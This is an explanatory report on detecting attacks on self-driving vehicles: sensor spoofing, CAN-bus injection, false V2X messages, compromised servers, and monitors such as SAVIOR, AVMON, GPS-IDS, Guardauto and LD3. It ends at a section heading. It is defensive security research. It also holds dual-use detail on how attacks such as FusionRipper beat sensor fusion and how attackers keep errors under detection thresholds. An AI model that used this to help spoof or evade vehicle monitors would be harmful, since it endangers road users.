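# Real-time threat detection and response in self-driving vehicles

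## Attacks on a self-driving vehicle and the signals that reveal them

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving vehicle, using data from the vehicle's own sensors and often data received by radio. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the vehicle needs no human help. An attacker who falsifies a sensor reading, alters the software or forges a message can change where the vehicle goes, and at the higher levels there may be no driver to notice.

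Real-time threat detection means spotting this interference while the vehicle is driving. The vehicle may then respond by disregarding a suspect sensor, slowing down, or making a safe stop, which means coming to rest in the least dangerous place it can reach. The main difference from ordinary computer security is how little time there is to respond. A car at motorway speed covers roughly 30 metres every second, so it can't spend an hour on an alarm as an office analyst might.

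### From the sensors to the brakes

A driverless car usually carries several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras provide detailed images that software uses to detect lane markings, signs and traffic lights, but they depend on light and weather. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points around the car, but heavy rain, fog and snow degrade it. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works in the dark and in bad weather but gives less detail. A satellite receiver gives the car's position, inertial sensors measure its acceleration and rotation, and other sensors measure the speed of each wheel and the steering angle.

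*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of the outward-looking sensors and the attacks on them, traces the data from those sensors to the throttle, steering and brakes. Perception software, mostly neural networks, turns images and point clouds into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. Localisation software estimates the car's position from the satellite receiver, the motion sensors and often a comparison of LiDAR scans with a map. Planning software then chooses a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few moments. Control software converts the trajectory into commands for the actuators, the devices that physically work the throttle, steering and brakes. As the car moves, the sensors measure the new situation and the cycle repeats.

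Somewhere along this path the software merges the sensor streams, a step engineers call fusion, and where this happens matters for security. Gupta and Passerone point out that if the software merges raw data or intermediate features, a falsified stream can spread into the shared picture before anything has checked it. If each sensor's software reaches its own conclusion first, the conclusions are easier to compare, but some accuracy is lost. Manufacturers also differ in how many sensors they have to compare. The survey lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi, but 8 to 11 outside cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, which therefore can't check its cameras against LiDAR.

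The vehicle's computing is spread over many electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run a function such as braking or steering. They exchange messages over shared wiring called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. By default, these messages carry no proof of who sent them, and newer versions of the standard have flaws of their own. Akowuah and Kong, in *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, list wheel speeds, steering angle, engine speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) among the readings that travel on the bus. Someone who can write to the bus may therefore be able to falsify these readings as well as the car's commands.

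Two further links reach outside the vehicle. V2X radio carries messages to and from other vehicles and roadside equipment. A car with failing brakes can warn nearby vehicles, which may stop in response. Cloud links connect the car to its manufacturer's or operator's servers, which send software updates and remote commands and usually also serve the owner's phone app. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), a review of cars whose functions depend largely on updatable software, lists unauthorised access and the distribution of compromised software among the threats to such connected systems. To guard against bad updates, it recommends checking where each one came from and whether anyone has altered it, and blocking a return to older versions.

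### Entry points and the three groups of signals

A monitor can draw on three groups of signals. Signals about the *surroundings* come from cameras, LiDAR and radar. *System state* signals cover the car's position, speed, acceleration and steering, and the behaviour of its computers. *Network* signals are the timing, origin and content of messages on the CAN bus, the V2X radio and the cloud link. An attack's entry point largely determines which of these signals it disturbs.

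Sensor attacks need no access to the car's electronics. In spoofing, the attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill required as low for cameras, where a printed patch may be enough, medium for LiDAR, which requires a calibrated laser, and medium to high for radar. To cause harm, the resulting error must pass through the rest of the driving system. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how these errors spread and under what conditions. A laser that makes a LiDAR miss an object can cause a collision, but only if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion, the attack continues with little interruption and a moving object is close. A laser that distorts the LiDAR's estimate of motion instead causes an error in the car's estimated position, which makes the car drift.

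*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this position-shifting kind. It targets SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which many robots and vehicles use to locate themselves by matching each LiDAR scan against earlier ones. The attack used false laser returns, coordinated over time to mislead the matching. These shifted the estimated position even in streets and indoor spaces full of distinctive features, where earlier attacks often failed. The same team's defence estimated the car's movement from its inertial sensors alone, which the laser did not affect, and compared the result with the LiDAR estimate. This detected the attack and reduced the drift.

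An attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network can also inject false messages or commands. Altered software can produce wrong outputs from correct inputs. Gupta and Passerone consider this the most direct safety risk among attacks on the driving models, because a hidden trigger can leave the software behaving normally until the attacker activates it. Attackers outside the vehicle can send false V2X messages, and an attacker with access to a remote service can send commands that look legitimate or block ones the car needs.

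| Attack, by entry point | Signal disturbed | Signal typically left untouched | Groups to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: LiDAR spoofing | Point cloud, and position estimated from it | Acceleration, rotation, wheel speed | Surroundings, system state |
| Sensor: satellite spoofing | Reported position and speed | Wheel speed, acceleration, view of the road | System state, surroundings |
| Sensor: altered road sign | Camera's reading of the sign | Map data, earlier sightings of the sign | Surroundings |
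| Internal network: injected message | Timing or content of CAN traffic | Motion measured by sensors that do not report over the affected bus | Network, system state |
| Software: altered driving program | Object list, trajectory or commands; perhaps computer load | Raw sensor data | System state, surroundings |
| Outside message: false V2X warning | Reported position or condition of other vehicles | The car's own camera, LiDAR and radar | Network, surroundings |
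| Remote service: false or blocked command | Cloud traffic, locking, starting | All driving sensors, until the car acts on the command | Network |

An attack can be detected only when a signal it has disturbed contradicts one it has not. The table covers attackers who control a single entry point. An attacker who controls two can sometimes make the false signals agree.

### Predict, compare, decide

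Detectors for all these attacks predict what a signal should be, compare the prediction with what arrives, and decide whether the difference is large enough for an alarm. On the CAN bus, the prediction may be about timing. If a control unit normally sends a message every 10 milliseconds, one that arrives after 3 is suspect. Predictions about the car's motion come from physics. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always holds, and give the example of a car on a slope with its brakes off, which gravity pulls downhill. If a spoofed satellite receiver reports that the car is standing still, the reading violates the invariant.

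The *residual*, *r = y − ŷ*, is the difference between the reading *y* and the prediction *ŷ*. A simple detector raises an alarm when the size of *r* exceeds a fixed *threshold*. Its errors are *false alarms*, raised when there is no attack, and *missed attacks*, which trigger no alarm. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at a steady 20 metres per second and its satellite receiver reports a position ten times a second. The detector starts from a position recorded before any attack and uses wheel speed to predict that the car advances 2 metres between reports. Ordinary measurement error rarely pushes the residual, the gap between the reported and predicted positions, past 0.5 metres, and the alarm threshold is 1 metre. An attacker shifts the reported position forward by 0.3 metres in the first false report and by a further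 0.3 metres in each one after that. Leaving measurement error aside, the first four residuals are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, so the fourth false report triggers the alarm. The detection delay is 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 6 metres.

A threshold of 0.5 metres would have caught the attack on the second report. But if ordinary error exceeds that threshold only once in a thousand readings, a detector that takes ten readings a second gives a false alarm about every 100 seconds, which passengers would not tolerate. A threshold of 1 metre would never catch an attacker who stops at an offset of 0.8 metres.

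The starting point of the prediction matters as much as the threshold. If the detector had started each prediction from the receiver's latest report, the prediction would have included the false offset, and the residual would have stayed at 0.3 metres however far the reported position drifted. Some detectors add up residuals over time to catch small persistent errors, and CUSUM is the standard method. The detection deadline is the latest moment at which an alarm can still prevent harm, and it depends on the traffic around the car.

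### Attacks, faults and rare road scenes

A large residual shows that prediction and measurement disagree, but not why. Engineers have compared readings with predictions for decades to detect broken equipment, but Akowuah and Kong distinguish that work from attack detection because it deals with equipment failures and random faults. Unlike a failing wheel sensor, an attacker can wait for a bend or a busy junction, keep the error just below the threshold, or disturb two sensors at once, which independent faults would rarely do. A detector that performs well on faults may therefore do much worse on attacks.

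Rare road scenes cause the opposite problem, because they look wrong although every sensor is working properly and nobody is interfering. Gupta and Passerone call such scenes *atomic road events*: an approaching ambulance, a pedestrian crossing against the lights, an unplanned construction zone, a sudden storm. To show how easily changed conditions upset image software, they altered one picture of a car and gave it to Inception-V3, a general image classifier. It labeled the car a "geyser" when they added simulated snow and a "planetarium" when they added a sun flare. They note that the classifier was never meant for driving, so the test gives no error rate for a real vehicle. It does illustrate why an abrupt change in the camera's output is weak evidence of an attack, though bad weather can also mask a real one.

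An ordinary failure can be serious even without an attacker. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway operations in November 2026 after a ban by California. The ban came after several cars entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Construction zones are on Gupta and Passerone's list.

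When a LiDAR suddenly registers an object ten metres ahead, the cause may be a spoofing laser, a defective receiver, spray from a lorry, or a child who has stepped out from behind a van. The car cannot identify the cause from that signal alone, yet the right response depends on it. The car should brake hard for a child, but an attacker using a laser may want it to do just that. Camera and radar can settle whether the object exists. If it does not, the sensor's history or the network traffic may help distinguish a fault from an attack.

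### How real the threat is

Most evidence about sensor attacks comes from demonstrations under conditions that favour the attacker. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a LiDAR attack on localisation, assumes that the victim follows a fixed, known route and relies on LiDAR alone, without satellite or inertial sensors. A robotaxi with a full set of sensors is a much harder target. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, notes that the attacker must also keep the false signal in step with a moving vehicle, which adds to the difficulty.

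Attacks on commercially available cars have had mixed results in tests. Akowuah and Kong cite an experiment in which researchers used ultrasound, radio and laser signals to blind the sensors of a Tesla Model S. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published methods for hiding road signs from cameras with printed stickers and tried them on four commercial car models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, attack-design model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

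Much of the gap may come from a design feature the team found in these commercial systems, which keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it. If the camera had twenty independent chances to detect the sign and the attack had a 90% chance of blocking each one, the attack would work only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power). Memory helps attacks that make a false sign appear, since one false detection is enough. Gupta and Passerone's conclusion that sensor inputs are the most exposed part of the vision system therefore holds for the effort an attack takes, but it is a much weaker guide to the chance of success on a given car.

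Attacks through software and networks have a longer history on road cars. In 2015 security researchers remotely accessed the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee and used it to interfere with the car's driving functions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Researchers also study flaws in software written for automated driving. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied static analysers, which examine code without running it, to the open-source driving systems Autoware, Apollo and openpilot.

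Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published the most recent broad count of car software flaws in September 2026. They analysed 413 vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024, mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database. External applications accounted for 36.2%, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, the systems that log and transmit vehicle data, for 14.8%, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). The share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating, according to *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026). The team separately scanned 20 open-source automotive projects and found 827 vulnerable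 libraries, which are reusable pieces of code that may appear in many products.

These figures describe reported weaknesses. Basu stressed that many may not be remotely exploitable or give access to driving controls, and only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The count covers only software, so it cannot be used to rank the threat from a flawed phone app against that from a roadside laser. The shift towards outside services is the most useful result for designing a monitor, because a compromised server can send the car a command while every sensor reading is correct. Basu advises manufacturers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from entertainment and other connected systems.

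Thieves have stolen ordinary cars by gaining physical access to the CAN bus and injecting the messages that start the vehicle. In January 2026, a cyberattack on Delta, a Russian provider of alarm systems for buildings and vehicles, left customers unable to unlock their cars or silence the alarms. Some reported that their engines shut down while the car was moving, though The Record could not verify those accounts (*Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*). In March, an attack blocked the servers of the US breathalyser firm Intoxalock, and thousands of people whose cars require a breath test to start could not drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026). Neither company runs self-driving cars, but both attacks began on company servers, so comparing LiDAR with camera data would not have detected them.

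## The case for monitoring the vehicle's own motion and computers

Attacks can reach a car by different routes, such as a false satellite position, a blinded camera or a forged steering command, but to do harm, nearly all of them must eventually change how the car moves or how its computers run. A monitor that watches for these changes therefore needs a good description of normal behaviour rather than a list of known attacks, and most of the signals it uses are already available in the car.

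The case for monitoring is strongest for motion. An attacker can choose what a satellite receiver reports, but the car's mass, tyres and geometry still determine how it responds to a turn of the wheel. A mismatch between the report and the response shows that something is wrong. To avoid one, the attacker would have to make the false readings follow every command as the car issues it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, point out that this takes knowledge of the vehicle's physics, control software and planned route, and that an outsider usually won't know the route. They tested a small rover driving in a straight line, switching its reported heading to +30, 0 and then −30 degrees. The false headings did not match the rover's commands, and the errors were large enough to detect. A road car's route is easier to predict, since anyone can see that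 a car on a motorway will probably stay in its lane.

The argument does not cover an attacker who can falsify every sensor and actuator signal at once, and *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) leaves that case out.

### From steering angle to alarm

The usual starting point is the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In the version that Quinonez and colleagues use, the inputs are the steering angle *δ* and the acceleration *a*. The state consists of the position (*x*, *y*), the heading *ψ* and the speed *v*. Two lengths describe the car: *F* and *R*, the distances from its centre of mass to the front and rear axles. The model first computes *β*, the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction in which its centre of mass travels:

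*β* = arctan( tan *δ* × *R* / (*F* + *R*) )

It then moves the car forward by a short time step Δ*t*:

- new *x* = *x* + *v* cos(*ψ* + *β*) Δ*t*
- new *y* = *y* + *v* sin(*ψ* + *β*) Δ*t*
- new *ψ* = *ψ* + (*v* / *R*) sin *β* Δ*t*
- new *v* = *v* + *a* Δ*t*

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second, with axles 2.8 metres apart and its centre of mass midway between them. If its front wheels turn by 1 degree, the model gives a *β* of half a degree and a turn of about 7 degrees per second. Within a second, the car should be more than a metre to the side of its old line. If the satellite receiver still shows a straight path, the residual exceeds a metre. The gyroscope's reading, which a false satellite signal does not affect, will match the model.

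Most designs use a Kalman filter to combine the prediction with the latest reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear equations like the ones above by approximating them as linear over each short step.

The last step is the decision. A CUSUM detector keeps a running sum *S* for each sensor and updates it with every residual *r*:

new *S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

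The drift parameter *b* is a fixed amount that stops ordinary errors from accumulating. Suppose ordinary residuals are around 0.1 metres, *b* is 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 1. Without an attack, the sum keeps falling back to zero. A spoofed position that holds the residual at 0.6 metres adds 0.4 to the sum with each reading and triggers the alarm on the third.

### Control invariants, SAVIOR and AVMON

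The 2018 design by Choi and colleagues uses what they call control invariants, equations that describe a vehicle's physics and its control software together. These linear equations give the next state as a weighted sum of the present state and the commands. The team found the weights through system identification, recording a vehicle on a set of missions and fitting the equations to the data. About five missions were enough for one quadcopter. They then inserted a check based on these equations into the vehicle's control program, without needing the source code.

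While the vehicle moves, the model runs on its own for a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle. The monitor averages the squared differences between the model's predictions and the sensor readings over that window. The model then restarts from the current readings, which include any false offset too small to trigger the alarm.

The tests covered eleven combinations of vehicle and control software, nine with drones and two with rovers. Six ran only in simulators. The team imitated attacks on sensors, motor signals and control settings with code inside the control program instead of sound or radio equipment. Each vehicle completed 20 normal missions without a false alarm. In 20 further missions per vehicle, the monitor detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. On the real rover, it detected a false steering signal in 0.1 seconds and a spoofed satellite position in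 0.6 seconds. Detecting a corrupted control setting on a quadcopter took 1.1 seconds because its effect on the motion built up gradually. Monitoring added less than 2.3% to the running time of the control program.

These are good results, but at the usual 95% confidence level, 220 missions without a false alarm are still compatible with a true rate of about one false alarm every 75 missions, or one every two months for a commuter.

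SAVIOR, the 2020 design, changed both the model and the decision rule. Quinonez and colleagues argued that linear equations fit turning vehicles badly, and that the resulting errors force designers to set a high threshold. They used the bicycle model for cars and twelve equations for drones, with an extended Kalman filter. They also replaced the fixed window with CUSUM, so an attacker could no longer benefit from the window's restarts.

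The researchers tested SAVIOR on a radio-controlled rally car that followed a lane line with a camera. When they shifted the apparent position of the line by 0.5 metres, the car drifted off the real line and SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. It used about 2% of the car's processor time. On a drone, SAVIOR detected nearly every attack with a false-alarm rate below 2%. At a similar detection rate, the team's version of an older method had a false-alarm rate of around 40%. Results on the car were similar.

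In simulation, a gust of wind caused SAVIOR to raise a false alarm because the drone's controller compensated for a force that SAVIOR's model did not include. Adding a wind sensor and a wind term to the model removed the alarm, but this kind of fix handles only one known disturbance at a time.

A more general remedy is to correct the equations' errors with a neural network. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) keeps the extended Kalman filter but first tunes the filter's noise assumptions with an optimisation program. It then trains a network to predict the filter's remaining error and subtracts that prediction from the residual. Its decision rule gives recent residuals more weight than old ones.

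On a closed-loop track, the standard filter's predicted position had an average error of 1.77 metres and a maximum of 8.92 metres. Tuning the filter reduced the average to 1.06 metres and the maximum to 6.46, while the learned correction reduced them to 0.16 and 0.49. On a straight track the standard filter's error never exceeded 0.16 metres, so nearly all the error on the closed loop came from the bends. In a test with false satellite positions for a ground vehicle, AVMON detected offsets of less than 1 metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above 5 metres. Across a set of drone missions, AVMON was also 0.6 seconds faster on average. On the test car, a small radio-controlled model, each check took about 4 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle.

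Quinonez and colleagues had already objected that a learned model may include motions the real vehicle cannot make, and that its alarms do not show what went wrong, whereas a physical equation shows which relation failed. AVMON partly addresses these objections by keeping the physical equations and learning only a correction to them. The correction's accuracy depends on the training data, and Abdo and colleagues accept that it may fall in completely new conditions, though they expect self-driving vehicles to operate mostly in known places with plenty of data. The network also takes the vehicle's sensor readings as input, including any that an attacker has falsified.

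Each newer team measured a much higher false-alarm rate for the previous method than its inventors had reported. The control-invariant method had no false alarms in its inventors' tests but a rate of about 40% in the SAVIOR tests. SAVIOR's rate was below 2% in its own tests but over 30% in the AVMON tests, at a sensitivity where AVMON stayed below 1%. These differences could have arisen without cheating, because the rate depends on how small the attacks are, how sharply the route bends and who tunes the threshold. A false-alarm rate from one test track is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another track, and a worse guide to the rate on a public road.

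### Building satellite navigation into the model

A spoofed satellite position also causes steering errors, because the planner uses the position to work out the direction of the next waypoint and the controller turns that direction into a steering command. *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) adds this chain to a bicycle model that includes the sideways forces on the tyres. Its detector tracks 14 quantities, including the number of satellites in use, the signal's geometric quality, the distance from the planned path, the steering angle and the rate of turn. A machine-learning model trained on labelled examples of normal driving and attacks then classifies each set of readings.

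The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale truck with a nominal speed of 1 metre per second. Unlike the teams above, Abrar and colleagues transmitted real false signals, at a strength that limited their range to 3 metres. They recorded 180 rounds of normal driving and 65 rounds under attack. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attack samples detected. The best classifier, a neural network, averaged an F1 of 94.4%.

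The results depended heavily on the classifier and on where its training data came from. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, scored 99.8% when trained on data from a university campus and tested on data from a park about four miles away. When trained on the park data and tested on the campus data, it found only 6% of the attack samples. The neural network, trained and tested the same way, found 86%.

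With a well-chosen threshold, the false-alarm rate on one recording was 0.21% of normal samples. The truck logged one sample per second, so this means a false alarm about every eight minutes. The delay is a bigger problem. The detector needed 10 seconds to detect the attack, against 23 for the filter already in the truck's autopilot. Abrar and colleagues call 10 seconds considerably high, though they note that the attack takes 4 to 7 seconds to displace the genuine signal. A car on a motorway covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. The attack was also not subtle, since the truck's apparent speed jumped to 80 metres per second in one recorded round. Abrar and colleagues suggest sampling more often, which should help, and combining several detection methods.

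A car's motion can also reveal a false reading about other vehicles. In simulations from *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025), a car in a line of traffic received a distance to the car ahead that was ten times too large, and its speed and acceleration began to oscillate. Random errors in the distance produced spikes instead. The paper proposes training detectors on normal driving so that such patterns stand out. However, the false distance is already affecting how the car drives by the time these patterns appear. Stop-and-go traffic also makes speeds oscillate.

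Two members of the GPS-IDS team have since combined their model of the vehicle's behaviour with a check on its software. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026), a control unit regularly computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the perception software's settings and neural-network weights. Any change to a file changes its hash. When a detector finds a compromised module, a verified fallback module takes over. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri tested the design on a small research car by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software.

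### Timing, processes and isolated components

The software check is needed because even a perfect motion model would miss some attacks. If altered planning software steers the car towards a wall, the car's steering, speed and heading still agree with one another, because the car is correctly carrying out a bad command. Detecting this from inside the car requires monitoring its computers.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what attacks do to a car's computers. The experiments used a small wheeled robot that steered by camera alone at 1 to 2 metres per second. Its camera delivered 30 frames a second, which left 33 milliseconds to process each one. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack. The table gives the averages. Steering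 deviation is the distance from the average steering value in runs without an attack. The deviation in those runs was 0.018.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten steering output | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| False lane lines projected on the road | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| Noise added to camera images | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
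| Camera images replaced with synthetic ones | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Small image changes, computed in one step | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Small image changes, computed in ten steps | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |

Delayed and dropped frames have a large effect on timing but hardly change the steering. Overwritten commands and projected lane lines change the steering substantially with little effect on timing, so a monitor that tracked only processor load and frame rate would miss them. Some of the averages are uncertain. The deviation for overwritten commands varied by almost as much as its average, and the extra processing time for delayed frames varied even more relative to its average.

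The most dramatic figure, the 3,360% rise, needs care because Nguyen and colleagues computed the altered images on the robot's own processor, which slowed the robot down. An attacker who printed a misleading pattern beforehand would not cause this slowdown. Timing therefore reveals only attacks that run on the car's computers or interrupt its data, regardless of what they do to the image.

The steering bias is harder to use than the table suggests, because the team could compare each run with undisturbed runs on the same track, which a car on an unfamiliar road cannot do. For overwritten commands, they proposed but did not test a simple substitute, which is to compare the command that leaves the driving software with the one that reaches the motors. This check would not detect projected lane lines, because every component works correctly on a false scene. SAVIOR's test car did detect a lane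 line that suddenly jumped by half a metre, since no movement of the car could explain the jump, but a false line that curves gently away from the real one may not jump at all.

Monitoring can track more than how fast processes run. *Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) divided the Autoware driving system into eight components, such as localisation, sensor fusion and path planning. It ran each in its own partition, a sealed-off environment with a fixed share of memory and processing power. Components with direct links to devices ran in full virtual machines, which isolate better, while the others ran in containers, which are faster. This should stop a crash or break-in in one partition from spreading to the others.

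Each partition has its own monitor, which checks memory and processor use against limits and past values. It compares the running programs with a list of permitted ones, because the same programs should run regardless of traffic. It also records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, and compares their pattern with one learned in clean runs. For the component that sends commands to the wheels, the monitor compares the messages on the CAN bus with the commands Autoware issued.

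A failure in one component can make healthy ones look faulty. If sensor fusion crashes, object tracking receives no data and its monitor raises an alarm too. Restarting both would waste time, so Guardauto searches for the root cause. When a monitor detects a failure, it first checks whether any component supplying data to the affected one has also failed. If one has, the monitor waits for it to recover and then checks again. A failed component restarts or switches to a backup only if none of the components supplying its data has failed. In five simulated cases with one to four simultaneous failures, this procedure always identified the right component.

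Cheng and colleagues found that isolation raised the average delay of a localisation message from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds, and that for larger messages the difference stayed within 5%. Starting a backup from scratch took 4.64 seconds on average, during which a car at motorway speed travels about 140 metres. Most of that time was due to a conflict between starting the backup and stopping the failed partition, and the team found that delaying the stop could largely avoid it. They assumed 0.65 seconds for a backup already running, and simulated recoveries on that basis took 1.5 seconds for a single failure and 2.7 seconds for four.

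All of this ran on a workstation using recorded road data, so the effect of the gap on a vehicle was not tested. The evaluation used one memory-exhaustion attack and one crash, both easy to recognise, and did not report a false-alarm rate. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the software underneath the partitions. It does not cover attacks on sensors, such as LiDAR spoofing, where the programs run as usual but on false data.

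### From small rovers to road cars

The main criticism of motion monitoring is that nearly all of these tests used drones, small rovers or simulations. The paper on LD3, a detector covered in the next section, tests a physics-based detector on road-car data and argues that road driving is more varied and leaves less room for error.

In the bicycle model with tyre forces, the response to steering depends on the car's mass, its speed and the stiffness of its tyres. All three stay nearly constant for a rover at walking pace, but a family car may carry one person or five, drive at 5 or 35 metres per second, and go from dry asphalt to ice in a single trip. Abrar and colleagues, by contrast, could simply set the tyre stiffness of their truck to 1 and its speed to 1 metre per second. The model also assumes that tyre force grows in proportion to the angle at which the tyre slides, which stops being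 true as a tyre nears the limit of its grip. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar conditions may cause false alarms and that a change in mass requires a different model. They suggest preparing several models in advance and adjusting the thresholds to the surroundings.

A typical car in a motorway lane has a margin of less than a metre on either side. AVMON's worst error on its closed-loop track, after tuning and learned correction, was 0.49 metres. A detector that checked each position reading on its own would need a threshold of about half a metre to avoid false alarms there, and an undetected error of that size would use up most of the margin.

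Manufacturers know the dynamics of their road cars in detail, which is an advantage over the test vehicles. Electronic stability control, standard on modern cars, already compares the turn the driver steers for with the turn the car makes. But it is designed to detect skids, which are much larger than a half-metre drift. Motion monitoring in general is better suited to large faults, such as a satellite position that jumps by five metres or a steering command that never reaches the wheels. A car needs a reference outside itself, such as a lane marking or a mapped kerb, to detect that it is half a metre too far left.

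## The case for checking sensors against each other and the road

A second approach to detection checks whether an object or position reported by one sensor agrees with the other sensors, with readings from a moment earlier and with the road itself. An attacker who falsifies a car's satellite signal, for example, does not change the lane markings. Forging one kind of evidence can be easy, but forging all of it consistently while the car moves is much harder. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim of "a universal defense" in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*.

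However, a car with several sensors also needs software that compares the right ones, as an attack on Baidu's robotaxi software showed.

### How satellite spoofing got past sensor fusion

Engineers generally believed that combining several position sources would defeat satellite spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested that belief on Baidu Apollo's localisation software, which uses a Kalman filter to combine inertial measurements with positions from satellites and LiDAR. A separate check in the software limits the influence of readings too far from the estimate, or discards them.

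This usually worked. Even with the best possible attack for each moment, 71% of attempts moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, short of the 90 or more needed to put a car off the road. But in a few cases the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. This happened when sensor noise and small errors in the algorithms had left the filter's estimate relatively uncertain. The filter then gave more weight to the false satellite position, which moved the estimate so far that the filter rejected the other sensors' readings as outliers. The team called this a take-over effect.

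Their attack, FusionRipper, probes for such a moment and then exploits it. On six recordings of real drives, with the best settings for each, it shifted the car's estimated position far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, provided the spoofing could last two minutes. A real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance, which lowered the average success rate to 84%. The attacker would also have to follow the car closely and track its position precisely. Because the tests used recordings, these rates don't include the difficulty of keeping a false signal on a moving car.

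The cameras did not help because the perception software in such systems looks for obstacles, and only the localisation software is responsible for noticing that the car has left its lane. The camera images showed the lane lines, but no part of the system compared them with the car's estimated position.

### LD3: comparing the map with the lane lines

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) added that comparison. Its system, LD3, works out the car's sideways offset from the centre of its lane in two ways. It looks up the fused position on a detailed map and measures the distance to the nearest lane centre. Separately, it runs the kind of camera software that already keeps many ordinary cars centred on motorways. If the lane is *w* wide and the left line is *d* from the middle of the car, the car is *w*/2 − *d* to the left of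 the lane's centre.

If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the camera detects the left line 0.95 metres away, the car is 0.8 metres left of centre. If the fused position puts the car in the centre, the residual is 0.8 metres. LD3 feeds this residual into a CUSUM detector with a drift parameter of 0.6 metres and an alarm threshold of 0.1, so a single reading of this size raises the alarm. A residual of 0.63 metres would take four readings, or about a fifth of a second at 20 readings a second.

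Where a lane splits, the camera software may lose one lane line or follow the wrong one. LD3 therefore takes the lane width from the map and relies on the nearer detected line, since a wrongly detected line is usually further away. The map also identifies junctions and other places without markings, where LD3 switches off its detector.

The comparison is only useful if the two measurements are independent. LiDAR can pick up lane paint, because paint reflects laser light differently from asphalt, so the fused position might already depend on the markings. Shen and colleagues checked this by editing LiDAR scans to erase the markings or move them sideways by half a lane. The average error of Apollo's LiDAR position stayed between 0.063 and 0.065 metres. Autoware's LiDAR software ignores reflected brightness, and its error did not change. Buildings, signs and roadside layout are probably much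 more useful than paint for finding a position on a map.

Shen and colleagues had LD3 compare the lane lines with the fused position, rather than directly with the satellite position, for two reasons. First, satellite positions are noisy even without an attack, while the fused position is normally accurate to centimetres, which allows a lower threshold. Second, FusionRipper's operator cannot predict when the attack will overcome the filter, and so cannot make this happen at a junction without markings. Of 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings, only 15 (0.8%) reached their goal where lane markings were missing.

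A similar detector gives some support to the first reason. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the lane offset measured by the camera with the offset calculated from the satellite position. Against gradual spoofing, 27% of the alarms from a CUSUM detector were false. A neural network that had learned how the difference between the two offsets normally behaves cut this to 2% and detected 90% of the falsified readings, with a delay of 0.6 seconds. The two teams used different data, so the comparison is loose.

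### Steering while the attack continues

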